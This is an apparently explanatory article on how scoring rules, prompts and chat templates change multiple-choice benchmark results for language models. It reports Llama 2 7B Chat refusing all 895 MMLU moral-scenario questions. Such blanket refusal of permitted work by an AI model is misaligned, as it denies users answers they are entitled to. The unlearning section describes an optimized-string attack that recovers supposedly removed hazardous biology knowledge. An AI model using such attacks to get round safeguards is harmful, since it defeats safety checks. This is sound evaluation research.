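LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by nearly 8 points under letter scoring but trailed it by 4 under full-answer scoring. All eight models tested were base models, so the scoring method can change the ranking even of models that have had no instruction tuning or RLHF.

The prompts also differed, but small changes in wording are unlikely to explain LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop. EleutherAI's prompt left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", but the HELM and original prompts also differed slightly from each other, and their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. The close agreement between the HELM and original scores also suggests that, after five examples, the base models nearly always wrote a letter when they were free to write anything.

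The pattern reverses at the bottom of the table. Three models near the 25% chance level under letter scoring reach 33% to 35% when scored on the option text. They may have learned some answers but been unable to pick the matching letter, or the wording of the options may have revealed some answers.

EleutherAI's harness later switched to letter scoring for MMLU, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. The change made the leaderboard's scores comparable with Meta's but did not settle which scoring rule is best. Hugging Face worried that restricting the choice to four letters might help weak models too much.

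### Linking each option to its letter

To do well under letter scoring, a model has to find the right option, match it to its letter, and give that letter a higher probability than the others. Robinson and colleagues call the ability to connect options with their letters *symbol binding*. GPT-3 often failed at this. For example, it chose A, the pizza, when the options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans" in that order. It still chose A after the first and last options were swapped, though A now stood for French beans.

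They measure symbol binding by presenting a question with its *n* options in every possible order and counting how often the model picks its favorite option:

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\text{number of orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice}}{n!}$$

PPA stands for proportion of plurality agreement. Across the 24 possible orders of four options, a model that always chooses the same option gets 100%, even if that option is wrong, and a model that always chooses the letter A gets 25%. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the largest InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. A smaller InstructGPT model stayed close to 25%, so further training alone was not enough for a high score.

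Robinson and colleagues then compared letter scoring with the best of three cloze scores, using five examples in the prompt. StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story, and RACE-m tests reading comprehension. The results, in percent:

| Test | Rule | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Best cloze | 57.4 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Letter | 41.4 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
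| StoryCloze | Best cloze | 76.4 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| StoryCloze | Letter | 70.8 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | Best cloze | 57.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| RACE-m | Letter | 50.2 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT beats GPT-3 by 1 point under cloze scoring and by 36 points under letter scoring. Most of the 36-point gap probably comes from skill with lettered options, since a gain in science knowledge should have widened the cloze gap too. Codex had a similar advantage without training on human preferences, so models can acquire this skill without RLHF.

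*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that tests symbol binding on its own. The prompt states a fact, such as "Corn is yellow", and then asks for the color of corn, with four lettered colors to choose from. Every model tested could name the color every time when it didn't have to use letters, so any mistake with letters comes from the format.

They gave this task to copies of the base model OLMo 0724 7B saved at different points in its pretraining. Accuracy jumped from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though some of these copies still did badly on harder tests. So a base model can learn symbol binding from ordinary text before it knows the answers to many exam questions.

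To find where in the network this happens, Wiegreffe and colleagues used a method called *activation patching*. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer contains *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method has four steps:

1. Run a question with the correct option at B, and save the model's internal state at the last token after each layer.
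2. Run the same question with the correct option at A.
3. During the second run, replace the state after one layer with the saved state, and measure whether the answer moves from A to B.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

In OLMo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the state after layer 24 changed the answer, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for most of the effect. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers first favored A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only around layer 29. This may be why some models do worse with unusual labels.

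Solved examples in the prompt left accuracy about the same but moved nearly all the probability onto the chosen letter. In the insulin question, they would lower the probability of "The". The score would barely change under letter scoring, but it could rise from zero to one point under written-answer scoring.

A model may select an option before it identifies the matching letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict two tuned models' answers from their internal states. They then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the probes could still predict the chosen option's position in the list, but not its letter. Near the point where the model gives its answer, this was reversed.

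If a model selects the right option internally but fails to turn that choice into a letter, scoring its output letter understates its ability. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) took the answer directly from one attention head, by checking which option the head matched most strongly with the end of the prompt. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, this gave 64.0% accuracy, compared with 39.2% from the output letters. For the Instruct version, the figures were 71.5% and 68.4%. Tuning raised the letter score by 29 points but the head's score by only 7.5, so much of the gain in the letter score seems to come from getting better at turning a choice into a letter.

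That result doesn't hold on every test. On MMLU, the head scored 3.4 points higher than the letters in the base model and 4.5 points higher in the Instruct model, so tuning did not narrow the gap. Tulchinskii and colleagues also used labeled questions to pick the best head for each test, an advantage the model's own output doesn't have.

In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the way options are presented still swayed models' choices after supervised tuning. They attributed this mainly to poor symbol binding, the ability to link each option's letter to its text. They reduced the bias by including the text of the options in the training loss as well as the letters.

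### Twenty-two models by letter and by cloze

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared letter and cloze scoring on a larger scale. They tested eleven base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, along with the tuned version of each. Their cloze scores are averages per token. Without solved examples, the mean accuracy over all 22 models was:

| Test | Chance, % | Letter, % | Cloze, % |
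|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Which rule is harder depends on the kind of task, according to Lee and colleagues. Many MMLU questions ask "Which of the following…", which requires comparing the options. HellaSwag items ask what happens next, for example after a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever. Continuing the story resembles pretraining, but a list of lettered options interrupts the story.

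The prompts probably also contribute to the split. The cloze prompt for MMLU is just the question, without "Answer:", so a base model may continue with another question. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 31.1% by cloze with no examples and 70.8% with one. A single example can't teach that much everyday knowledge, so it more likely helped by establishing that an answer follows the question.

The letter prompt for HellaSwag has the opposite problem, because it ends in "Completion:", which suggests a sentence more than a letter. The base version of Mistral Small 24B scored only 25.2% by letter on HellaSwag, although it could handle lettered options in a more familiar layout, scoring 78.2% on MMLU without examples.

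Solved examples help far more in some models than in others. On HellaSwag, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Letter, no examples | Letter, one | Letter, ten | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 25.2 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 25.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
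| Mistral Small 24B, Instruct | 86.3 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 36.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 78.9 | 79.8 |

With one example, Qwen3-14B-Base scores 54 points higher, well above its cloze score. The same happens in all six Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more. Llama 3.2 1B stays at chance even with ten examples. So the 34.4% average for HellaSwag combines models that can't use the letters at all with models that only needed one example of the format.

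The two Mistral models differ by 61 points under letter scoring without examples, by 12 points with ten examples, and by less than 1 point under either cloze condition. An evaluator could report a large benefit from tuning or almost none using the same two models and questions.

Examples close less of the gap between letter and cloze scoring on MMLU. Qwen3-14B-Base scores 36 points higher with letter scoring than with cloze scoring when given no examples, and 24 points higher when given ten. Questions that depend on comparing the options remain hard to score without showing the model those options.

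However, the nature of the task doesn't predict which rule works better for each question. Lee and colleagues labeled some questions by their grammar, assigning unfinished sentences to cloze scoring and most other questions to letter scoring, and trained a classifier to do the same. This lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.9 points compared with using the better single rule for every question. Many MMLU items, including the earlier glucose item, are unfinished sentences, but models evidently do better on them when they can see the options.

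A second classifier, trained on the models' own successes and failures, raised scores on HellaSwag by 5.7 points and on PIQA by 7.4. These gains may not be real, because the paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the index of the correct answer, and a model always picks the same letter, the classifier can inflate the score by choosing letter scoring whenever that letter is correct.

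The published numbers fit this suspicion. Llama 3.2 1B gets 25.1% of HellaSwag right by letter, about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. If it also got 62.7% of the remaining questions right, which is its cloze accuracy, its total would be 72.1%. The reported score with the classifier is 71.8%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88.1%, and the reported score is 88.4%.

### The OLMES standard

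Because evaluators have so many choices, scores from different publications often conflict. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC-Challenge. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze scoring, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were nearly tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta used letter scoring and reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same two models. Both sources used 25 solved examples and labeled the result only as ARC-Challenge.

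The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, proposed OLMES (Open Language Model Evaluation Standard) to fix every detail for ten multiple-choice tests. Its main rules are:

1. Use the test questions if their answers are public, and otherwise the validation questions. If there are more than 1,500, take a fixed sample of 1,000, except on MMLU, where all 14,042 count.
2. Use the exact published prompt, normally with "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" at the end.
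3. Put the same five solved examples in every prompt for a test. People chose these by hand, with a balanced mix of correct letters.
4. For cloze scoring, use the normalization set for that test. This is PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, per character for five others including MMLU and HellaSwag, and none for the remaining two.
5. Score every model by letter and by cloze, and report the higher result.
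6. For MMLU, average the scores of the 57 subjects, so that each subject counts equally.

The fifth rule exists because cloze scoring suits weak models and letter scoring suits strong ones. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 base models scored near chance by letter but clearly above it by cloze, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and only 69.0% by cloze. The better method can also change as a single model trains. During the pretraining of OLMo-7B-0424, letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose well above the cloze scores, which leveled off.

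OLMES would have prevented the 2023 confusion, since everyone who follows it uses the same prompts and rules. It also makes some comparisons fairer. When the Allen Institute announced OLMo-7B-0424, the headline was a 24-point improvement on MMLU. Under OLMES, the new model scores 54.4% and the original OLMo-7B scores 40.5%, a gain of about 14 points. The likely reason for the smaller gain is that OLMES uses the older model's cloze score instead of its letter score, which was near chance.

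But the 40.5% comes from cloze scoring and the 54.4% from letter scoring, so even the smaller gain combines new knowledge with a change of scoring rule. The same problem affects any comparison between models on opposite sides of the crossover, such as Falcon-7B's 42.1% on MMLU (cloze) and Llama 2 7B's 46.2% (letter). Reporting both scores for each model would show when a comparison mixes the two rules, and it needs no extra runs because rule 5 already requires both.

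Gu and colleagues designed OLMES for base models and left chat prompts and the extraction of written answers to future work. Reporting the higher score also does not correct for differences in how much models have trained on lettered questions. Researchers have sometimes used cloze scoring to correct for these differences, with mixed success.

### Letters and text after unlearning

The choice of scoring rule also affects safety research. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers often test it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. If unlearning worked, the model should score near chance, even after a little fine-tuning on harmless data.

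Many models fail the second part. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki's team in which unlearning cut a model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five harmless samples brought it back to 62.4%, which suggests that the model had kept the knowledge.

Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of test with two scoring rules. Fine-tuned models tended to regain the accuracy they had before unlearning under letter scoring, but did not recover in the same way under cloze scoring, which uses the average log-probability per token of each option's text. The difference was clearest for models treated with negative preference optimization, an unlearning method related to DPO. A team that used only letter scoring would conclude that the unlearning had failed, but might conclude the opposite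 from cloze scoring alone.

The same split appeared when they attacked an unlearned model by putting an optimized string of text in front of each question. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when scored by letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer in its own words. Part of that gap is expected, since it is easier to guess correctly among four letters than in free text.

These results show that a recovered letter score is weak evidence that the dangerous knowledge survived. They don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to an option's exact wording. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors invented after the model's release. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors, about whom it could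 have known nothing.

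## When the first token and the written answer disagree

Letter scoring takes the most probable option letter at the first token of a model's reply as its answer. A tuned model may instead be likely to start with "Sure", an apology or an explanation, particularly if raters rewarded friendly, explained answers during preference training. The top letter can then differ from the option the model would name later in its reply.

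This example uses invented numbers and the version of the glucose question where the correct answer, GLUT4, is option C. At the start of its reply, a tuned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95, "A" 0.004, "C" 0.002, and "B" and "D" 0.001 each. Letter scoring picks A. But after the words "Sure! The correct answer is", the same model gives "C" a probability of 0.90, so a user would very likely see the right answer.

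If an opening letter always counts as a choice, the probability that a reply to prompt *x* ends up choosing option *k* is:

$$P(\text{choice}=k\mid x) = P(k\mid x) + \sum_{o} P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{choice}=k\mid x,o)$$

Here *o* stands for any opening token that isn't an option letter. Letter scoring uses only the first term. In the example, the four letters account for 0.8% of possible replies, and the other 99.2% depend on the sum.

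The first token can also be misleading when it matches an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article, not the model's choice.

### Six tuned models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first token and the written answer disagree. They tested six tuned open-weight models: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They used questions from MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion-survey questions.

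Each opinion question came with one of four instructions. The loosest asked the model to select one of the listed options. The second added "only give a single letter", and the third told the model to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a dummy question with the line "Answer: C". The team shuffled the options into ten orders and averaged the results.

For every question they recorded the top letter at the first position, then let the model write its full reply and had a trained classifier identify the option it chose. The classifier for the opinion questions, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on hand-labeled replies, was right on 99% of test replies. The *mismatch rate* is the share of *N* questions on which the two readings differ:

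$$M = \frac{\#\{q : \text{letter choice}(q) \ne \text{written choice}(q)\}}{N}$$

On MMLU, the team used the "only give a single letter" instruction and no solved examples:

| Model | Mismatch, % | Accuracy by text, % | Accuracy by letter, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
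| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Llama 2 7B Chat's first token and written answer disagree on more than half the questions, yet the scores from the two methods differ by only 6.1 points. The disagreements partly cancel out because on some questions only the written answer is right, on others only the first token is, and on others both are wrong. Nearly equal scores therefore don't guarantee that the two methods agree on each question. Mixtral's scores are 0.4 points apart, but its first token and written answer differ on one question in eleven.

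On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B Chat and fell to 13.3% for the 70B version. Stricter wording lowered the rate for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but did not eliminate mismatches, because a model can still ignore the instruction to start its answer with a single letter.

The dummy example led to more mismatches than the strictest instruction in five of the six models. In Llama 2 70B Chat, "C" was the top letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. The model had apparently copied the letter from the example's line "Answer: C". When the team changed that line to "Answer: A/B/C", both the top letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B. An opinion question has no correct option, so any letter in the example can act as a hint.

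### Refusals

Some mismatches occur because the model refuses to choose an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat refused 51.4% of the time on OpinionQA (by coincidence, the same figure as its MMLU mismatch rate), while the 70B version refused less than 10% of the time. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot", for which the scoring software gets "As" as the first token.

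Refusals also occur on tests that have right answers. One of MMLU's 57 subjects, moral scenarios, asks whether the narrator of a short story does something clearly wrong. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 7B Chat refused all 895 questions in this subject, so it scored zero when its written answers were graded. Letter scoring can't register a refusal on MMLU, so the model still got credit whenever its most probable letter was right.

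These questions make up 6.4% of the test. If the 7B model had guessed at random on them, its text score would have been about 1.6 points higher, and the gap between its text and letter scores would have been 7.7 points instead of 6.1. That may be why the 13B model has a slightly larger gap, 7.4 points, despite a much lower mismatch rate. *Look at the Text* itself gives the 7B model's text score as 43.1% instead of 41.0%, with the same letter score, so the exact size of that model's gap is uncertain.

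The better score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A user who asks one of these questions gets no answer, and the text score reflects that. But a zero is a misleading estimate of what the model learned about ordinary moral judgments, and the first-token letters might contain some information that the refusals hide.

### Selection bias

*Selection bias* is a preference for a particular letter or position regardless of what the option says. *Look at the Text* measures it through recall. The recall for A, *r*<sub>A</sub>, is the share of questions with A as the correct answer on which the model picks A. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four recalls around their mean:

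$$\text{RStD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}} (r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

RStD is the standard deviation of a model's recall across the answer options. A model that always picks A has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which gives an RStD of 43.3 points. A model that is right half the time whichever option is correct has an RStD of 0, but so does a model that refuses every question, as Llama 2 7B Chat did on moral scenarios. A low RStD therefore needs to be checked against accuracy.

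The study also shuffled the options repeatedly and calculated the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In this formula, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of runs in which the model chose option text *i*. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same text, 1 if it splits evenly between two, and 2 if it splits evenly among four. These are the averages on MMLU:

| Model | Mismatch, % | Entropy by letter | Entropy by text |
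|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the first three models, written answers were much more stable than letter choices and had less selection bias. Typing errors and swapped words in the question produced the same pattern, with smaller differences. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") changed the letter choice on up to nearly 70% of questions in the Llama and Gemma models, far more often than it changed the written choice.

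Mistral was the exception because its written answers were no more stable than its letters, and slightly less stable when the question contained errors. It usually began with an option letter, so the two methods gave much the same result. When they differed, it was sometimes because the written answer was that no option was correct, which letter scoring doesn't allow. In *My Answer is C*, the exception was Mixtral, whose letters were more consistent than its text on opinion questions.

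Refusals complicate these comparisons because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B Chat refused about half the time on OpinionQA, which probably explains much of the apparent stability of its written answers there. On MMLU, the 895 moral-scenario refusals are too few to explain the difference between 1.04 and 0.68.

Evaluators can also try to correct the first-token letters with PriDe, which estimates how much a model favors each letter in general and removes that preference from its probabilities. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where the mismatch rate exceeded 50%, the uncorrected written answers were still more accurate and had less selection bias than the corrected letters. Even after PriDe removes the preference among letters, the chosen letter may differ from what the model would write.

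Part of the problem was that the Llama 2 models always started with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving its letter. Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the letter choices slightly more robust, though still less robust than the written answers.

Some selection bias exists before tuning. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand recommendations, showed each list in both orders because base models favored the brand listed first.

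### Newer open-weight models

Cappelletti's team looked at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and checked whether it was an option letter. They then repeated the test after *prefilling*, which means placing the start of an answer in the assistant's turn so that the model has to continue it. Their opening was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". These are results on MMLU, in percent:

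| Tuned model | A letter ranks first | Letter score | A letter ranks first, prefilled | Letter score, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 63.1 | 99.3 | 68.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 76.4 | 41.2 | 79.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 | 68.9 | 97.0 | 69.1 |

The problem persisted after Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B would have begun its answer with a letter on fewer than one question in ten. Its letter score was still 63.1%, far above chance, so the small probabilities it gave the letters were highly informative about the right option. Prefilling raised the score by 5.3 points.

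Other models lost far more. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% by letter and 72.1% after prefilling. Its score also reached 70.2% when Cappelletti and colleagues added an instruction to answer only with one of the options. The same instruction lowered Mistral Nemo's score from 65.1% to 58.1%. An evaluator who knew only the 33.9% would conclude that Gemma 2 had learned much less than Qwen2 7B, but after prefilling, Gemma 2 scores 3 points higher.

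These figures measure accuracy and whether the first token is valid. They don't include a mismatch rate, because the main tables don't compare the first-token letter with the written choice on each question.

A larger study of opinion surveys, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the original OpinionQA tests. Tuned Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models predicted how particular people had answered political surveys, and the researchers compared eight ways of obtaining the models' answers. They varied the order of the options and whether they were lettered, then measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

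For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities reached only 0.27, while letting the model write freely and then classify its own text reached 0.76. Forcing the model to write a short JSON object, in which the only free part was one of the allowed answers, took less compute and reached 0.74. Like prefilling, this moves the choice to a position where an answer naturally comes next. Ahnert and colleagues advise against first-token methods for simulated surveys, but they caution that their results may not carry over to knowledge tests.

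The most detailed recent evidence comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They add up the probability of all the permitted answers' first tokens, which they call the *option mass*:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_{t\in F} p(t\mid x)$$

For letter scoring, *F* contains A, B, C and D. The option mass is 0.008 in the "Sure" example above and 0.24 in the earlier insulin example. When the option mass is below 0.5, the model is more likely than not to begin with something other than a permitted answer. The calculation needs no answer key, so an evaluator can run it on any open-weight model before trusting the score.

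The main test quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3 models began by answering the quoted question instead. In one case, "A" had a probability of almost exactly 1, and the five numbers together had a probability of about five trillionths. The software still calculated a forecast from the probabilities of the five numbers. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked the questions that a reader got right above those the reader got wrong 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the opening of the model's answer prefilled, the figure was 62%.

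A second test, on MMLU, used lm-polygraph, a software library that prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and takes the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. On 500 questions, the most probable next token was an option letter 496 times for Qwen3-8B and 500 times for Qwen3-14B. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But when Guo and colleagues compared "True" only with "False", using the same tiny probabilities at the same position, ranking accuracy rose to 66%.

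So a low option mass means the score may be meaningless, but doesn't prove it. The small probability left on the options was useless in the forecasts, moderately useful for "True" and "False", and good enough for Llama 3.1 8B to score 63% on MMLU. The only way to find out is to compare the most probable letters with the answers the model writes.

Evaluators keep using letter scoring because scoring written answers has its own problems. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reads only the first position, arguing that parsing full replies is easily broken by formatting, casing and verbosity. The choice of method also depends on access to a model's probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks the options by log-likelihood for open-weight models but uses written answers for closed models, whose probabilities are unavailable. A gap between an open and a closed model on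 that test could come partly from the scoring rule.

### RLHF as a suspected cause

Llama 2 Chat went through RLHF and had high mismatch rates, but neither of the 2024 studies can establish that RLHF caused them. The studies tested no base models, so they lack a baseline, and the tuned models differ in much more than whether they had RLHF.

Meta trained all three Llama 2 Chat models with supervised tuning and then RLHF, and Google did the same with Gemma 7B Instruct. Mistral AI says it fine-tuned the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct on public instruction data, and does not mention preference training. It trained Mixtral Instruct with supervised tuning and then DPO, and has published little about how it made Mistral 7B v0.2.

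The mismatch rates don't correspond to these training recipes. Llama 2 7B and 70B went through the same kind of training, yet their rates on MMLU are 51.4% and 13.2%. Mixtral, which had preference training, has a lower rate than the first Mistral 7B Instruct, which apparently had none. So a model's first token and written answer can agree closely after preference training, but the comparison doesn't show that DPO reduces mismatch, because Mixtral is also larger.

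*My Answer is C* suggests that heavy tuning on conversational or safety data causes the mismatch between the first token and the written answer. This explanation fits the refusals and friendly openings, but the study didn't vary the training data to test it. Supervised tuning alone could have the same effect, since training on full-sentence answers makes a model less likely to start with an answer letter.

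*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares training stages on a different task. It measured how often models give the most common answer to 96 requests for a single word. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised tuning, then changed little with DPO and reinforcement learning. Part of the increase comes from learning to answer at all, because the base model was only continuing text.

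Tuning also raises the probability of the most likely first token. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gives that token an average probability of 99.5% on school maths problems, while the base model spreads the probability more widely. Forcing the tuned model to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it got the problem right. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined open-ended questions on which the first token was already wrong. The probability of that token stayed near 30% across model sizes in base models but rose with size in tuned models.

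This may explain why tuned models fall at both extremes. If the near-certain opening is an option letter, letter scoring and the written answer will almost always agree. If it is "Sure" or "The", the four letters split the little probability that remains. If this explanation is right, mismatch depends mostly on which opening the model learned for this kind of prompt, and it could have learned that opening at any training stage. None of these studies measured mismatch after each stage, so how much RLHF contributes is still unknown.

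### Reasoning models

Reasoning models normally work through a question before choosing an answer, so letter scoring, which takes a letter from the start of the reply, captures the answer they would give without that reasoning. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) treated single-token answers as impossible for reasoning models and used them only for the non-reasoning models among the 27 they tested.

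Asking the model to reason but scoring the answer letters at the first token is no better. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) points out that the scorer then takes an answer from the position where the prompt has led the model to start an explanation.

Many recent open-weight models have a switch that turns off long reasoning, which makes letter scoring feasible. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch to compare letter scores with and without reasoning on 87 kinds of decision, including knowledge questions, phishing detection and forecasting. Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly 70.2% of the time without reasoning and 75.6% with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first. Immediate letter scoring therefore understates this model's accuracy by about 5 points, although the gap on MMLU alone could be different.

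Brief reasoning can make a model less accurate than no reasoning. With a limit of 128 tokens, Gemma-4-26B-A4B's accuracy fell by 4.6 points and DiffusionGemma's fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, possibly because the limit cut the reasoning off midway. Longer reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B overconfident. Its average confidence in its chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, far more than its accuracy did.

Reasoning can't be turned off in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so Chen and colleagues let them finish reasoning before reading the label probabilities at the start of the final answer. This doesn't guarantee a usable letter. Ahnert's team also read the first token after the reasoning, and found that token-based methods produced more invalid answers than the alternatives, especially for reasoning models.

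A model with reasoning switched off ("no-think" mode) can still do a lot of working in its visible reply, whereas letter scoring allows none. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a maths competition. With reasoning off, the model still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem and solved 24% of the problems, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with reasoning on.

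Comparisons of a model with reasoning on and off often change the scoring rule as well. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) scores Gemma 4 by the probabilities of the options when reasoning is off, and by the letter in a final "Answer:" line when it is on. The parser found a valid answer every time, so comparisons within one mode are sound. But a difference between the modes includes both the benefit of reasoning and any effect of the change in scoring.

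Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove selection bias either. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B about each MMLU option in turn and counted the option with the highest probability of "Yes" as its choice. The model favored C. After up to 100 tokens of reasoning, it chose C almost every time and never chose D, although the correct answers are spread evenly. When it had to reason about each option separately, its choices became nearly as balanced as the answer key.

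Written answers can also overstate what a reasoning model knows. With the options in view, it can rule out implausible ones or test each against the question. Raman and colleagues estimate this advantage from accuracy with the options, *A*<sub>MC</sub>, and accuracy when the model must answer without seeing them, *A*<sub>FT</sub>. For *k* options:

$$E = \Big(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\Big) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

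Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. If it guessed on the rest, four options would raise its score to 70%. If it actually scores 85%, then *E* is the remaining 15 points, and the model must have gained them by using the options in some way better than guessing. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results. A reasoning model's letter score can therefore understate its knowledge while its written score on the same questions overstates it.

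## Chat templates, prompt examples and answer extraction

A tuned model's score depends on whether the evaluation harness applies the chat template, where it puts the solved examples, and how it extracts the answer from the reply. The earlier insulin question, with the beta cells of the pancreas as option C, illustrates the effect of these settings.

### One question with and without the template

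EleutherAI's harness would build the two versions of the prompt from these pieces, in order:

| Piece | Plain prompt | With the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Marker that opens the user's turn |
| 2 | Question: Which part of the body makes insulin? | Question: Which part of the body makes insulin? |
| 3 | A. Liver<br>B. Kidneys<br>C. The beta cells of the pancreas<br>D. Muscle tissue | A. Liver<br>B. Kidneys<br>C. The beta cells of the pancreas<br>D. Muscle tissue |
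| 4 | Answer: | Answer: |
| 5 | – | Marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Scored text | A space and a letter | A letter alone |

According to EleutherAI's documentation, its evaluation harness drops the space before the answer when the chat template is on, because the template handles the spacing. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front, so letter scoring may use different probabilities when the template is on than when it is off.

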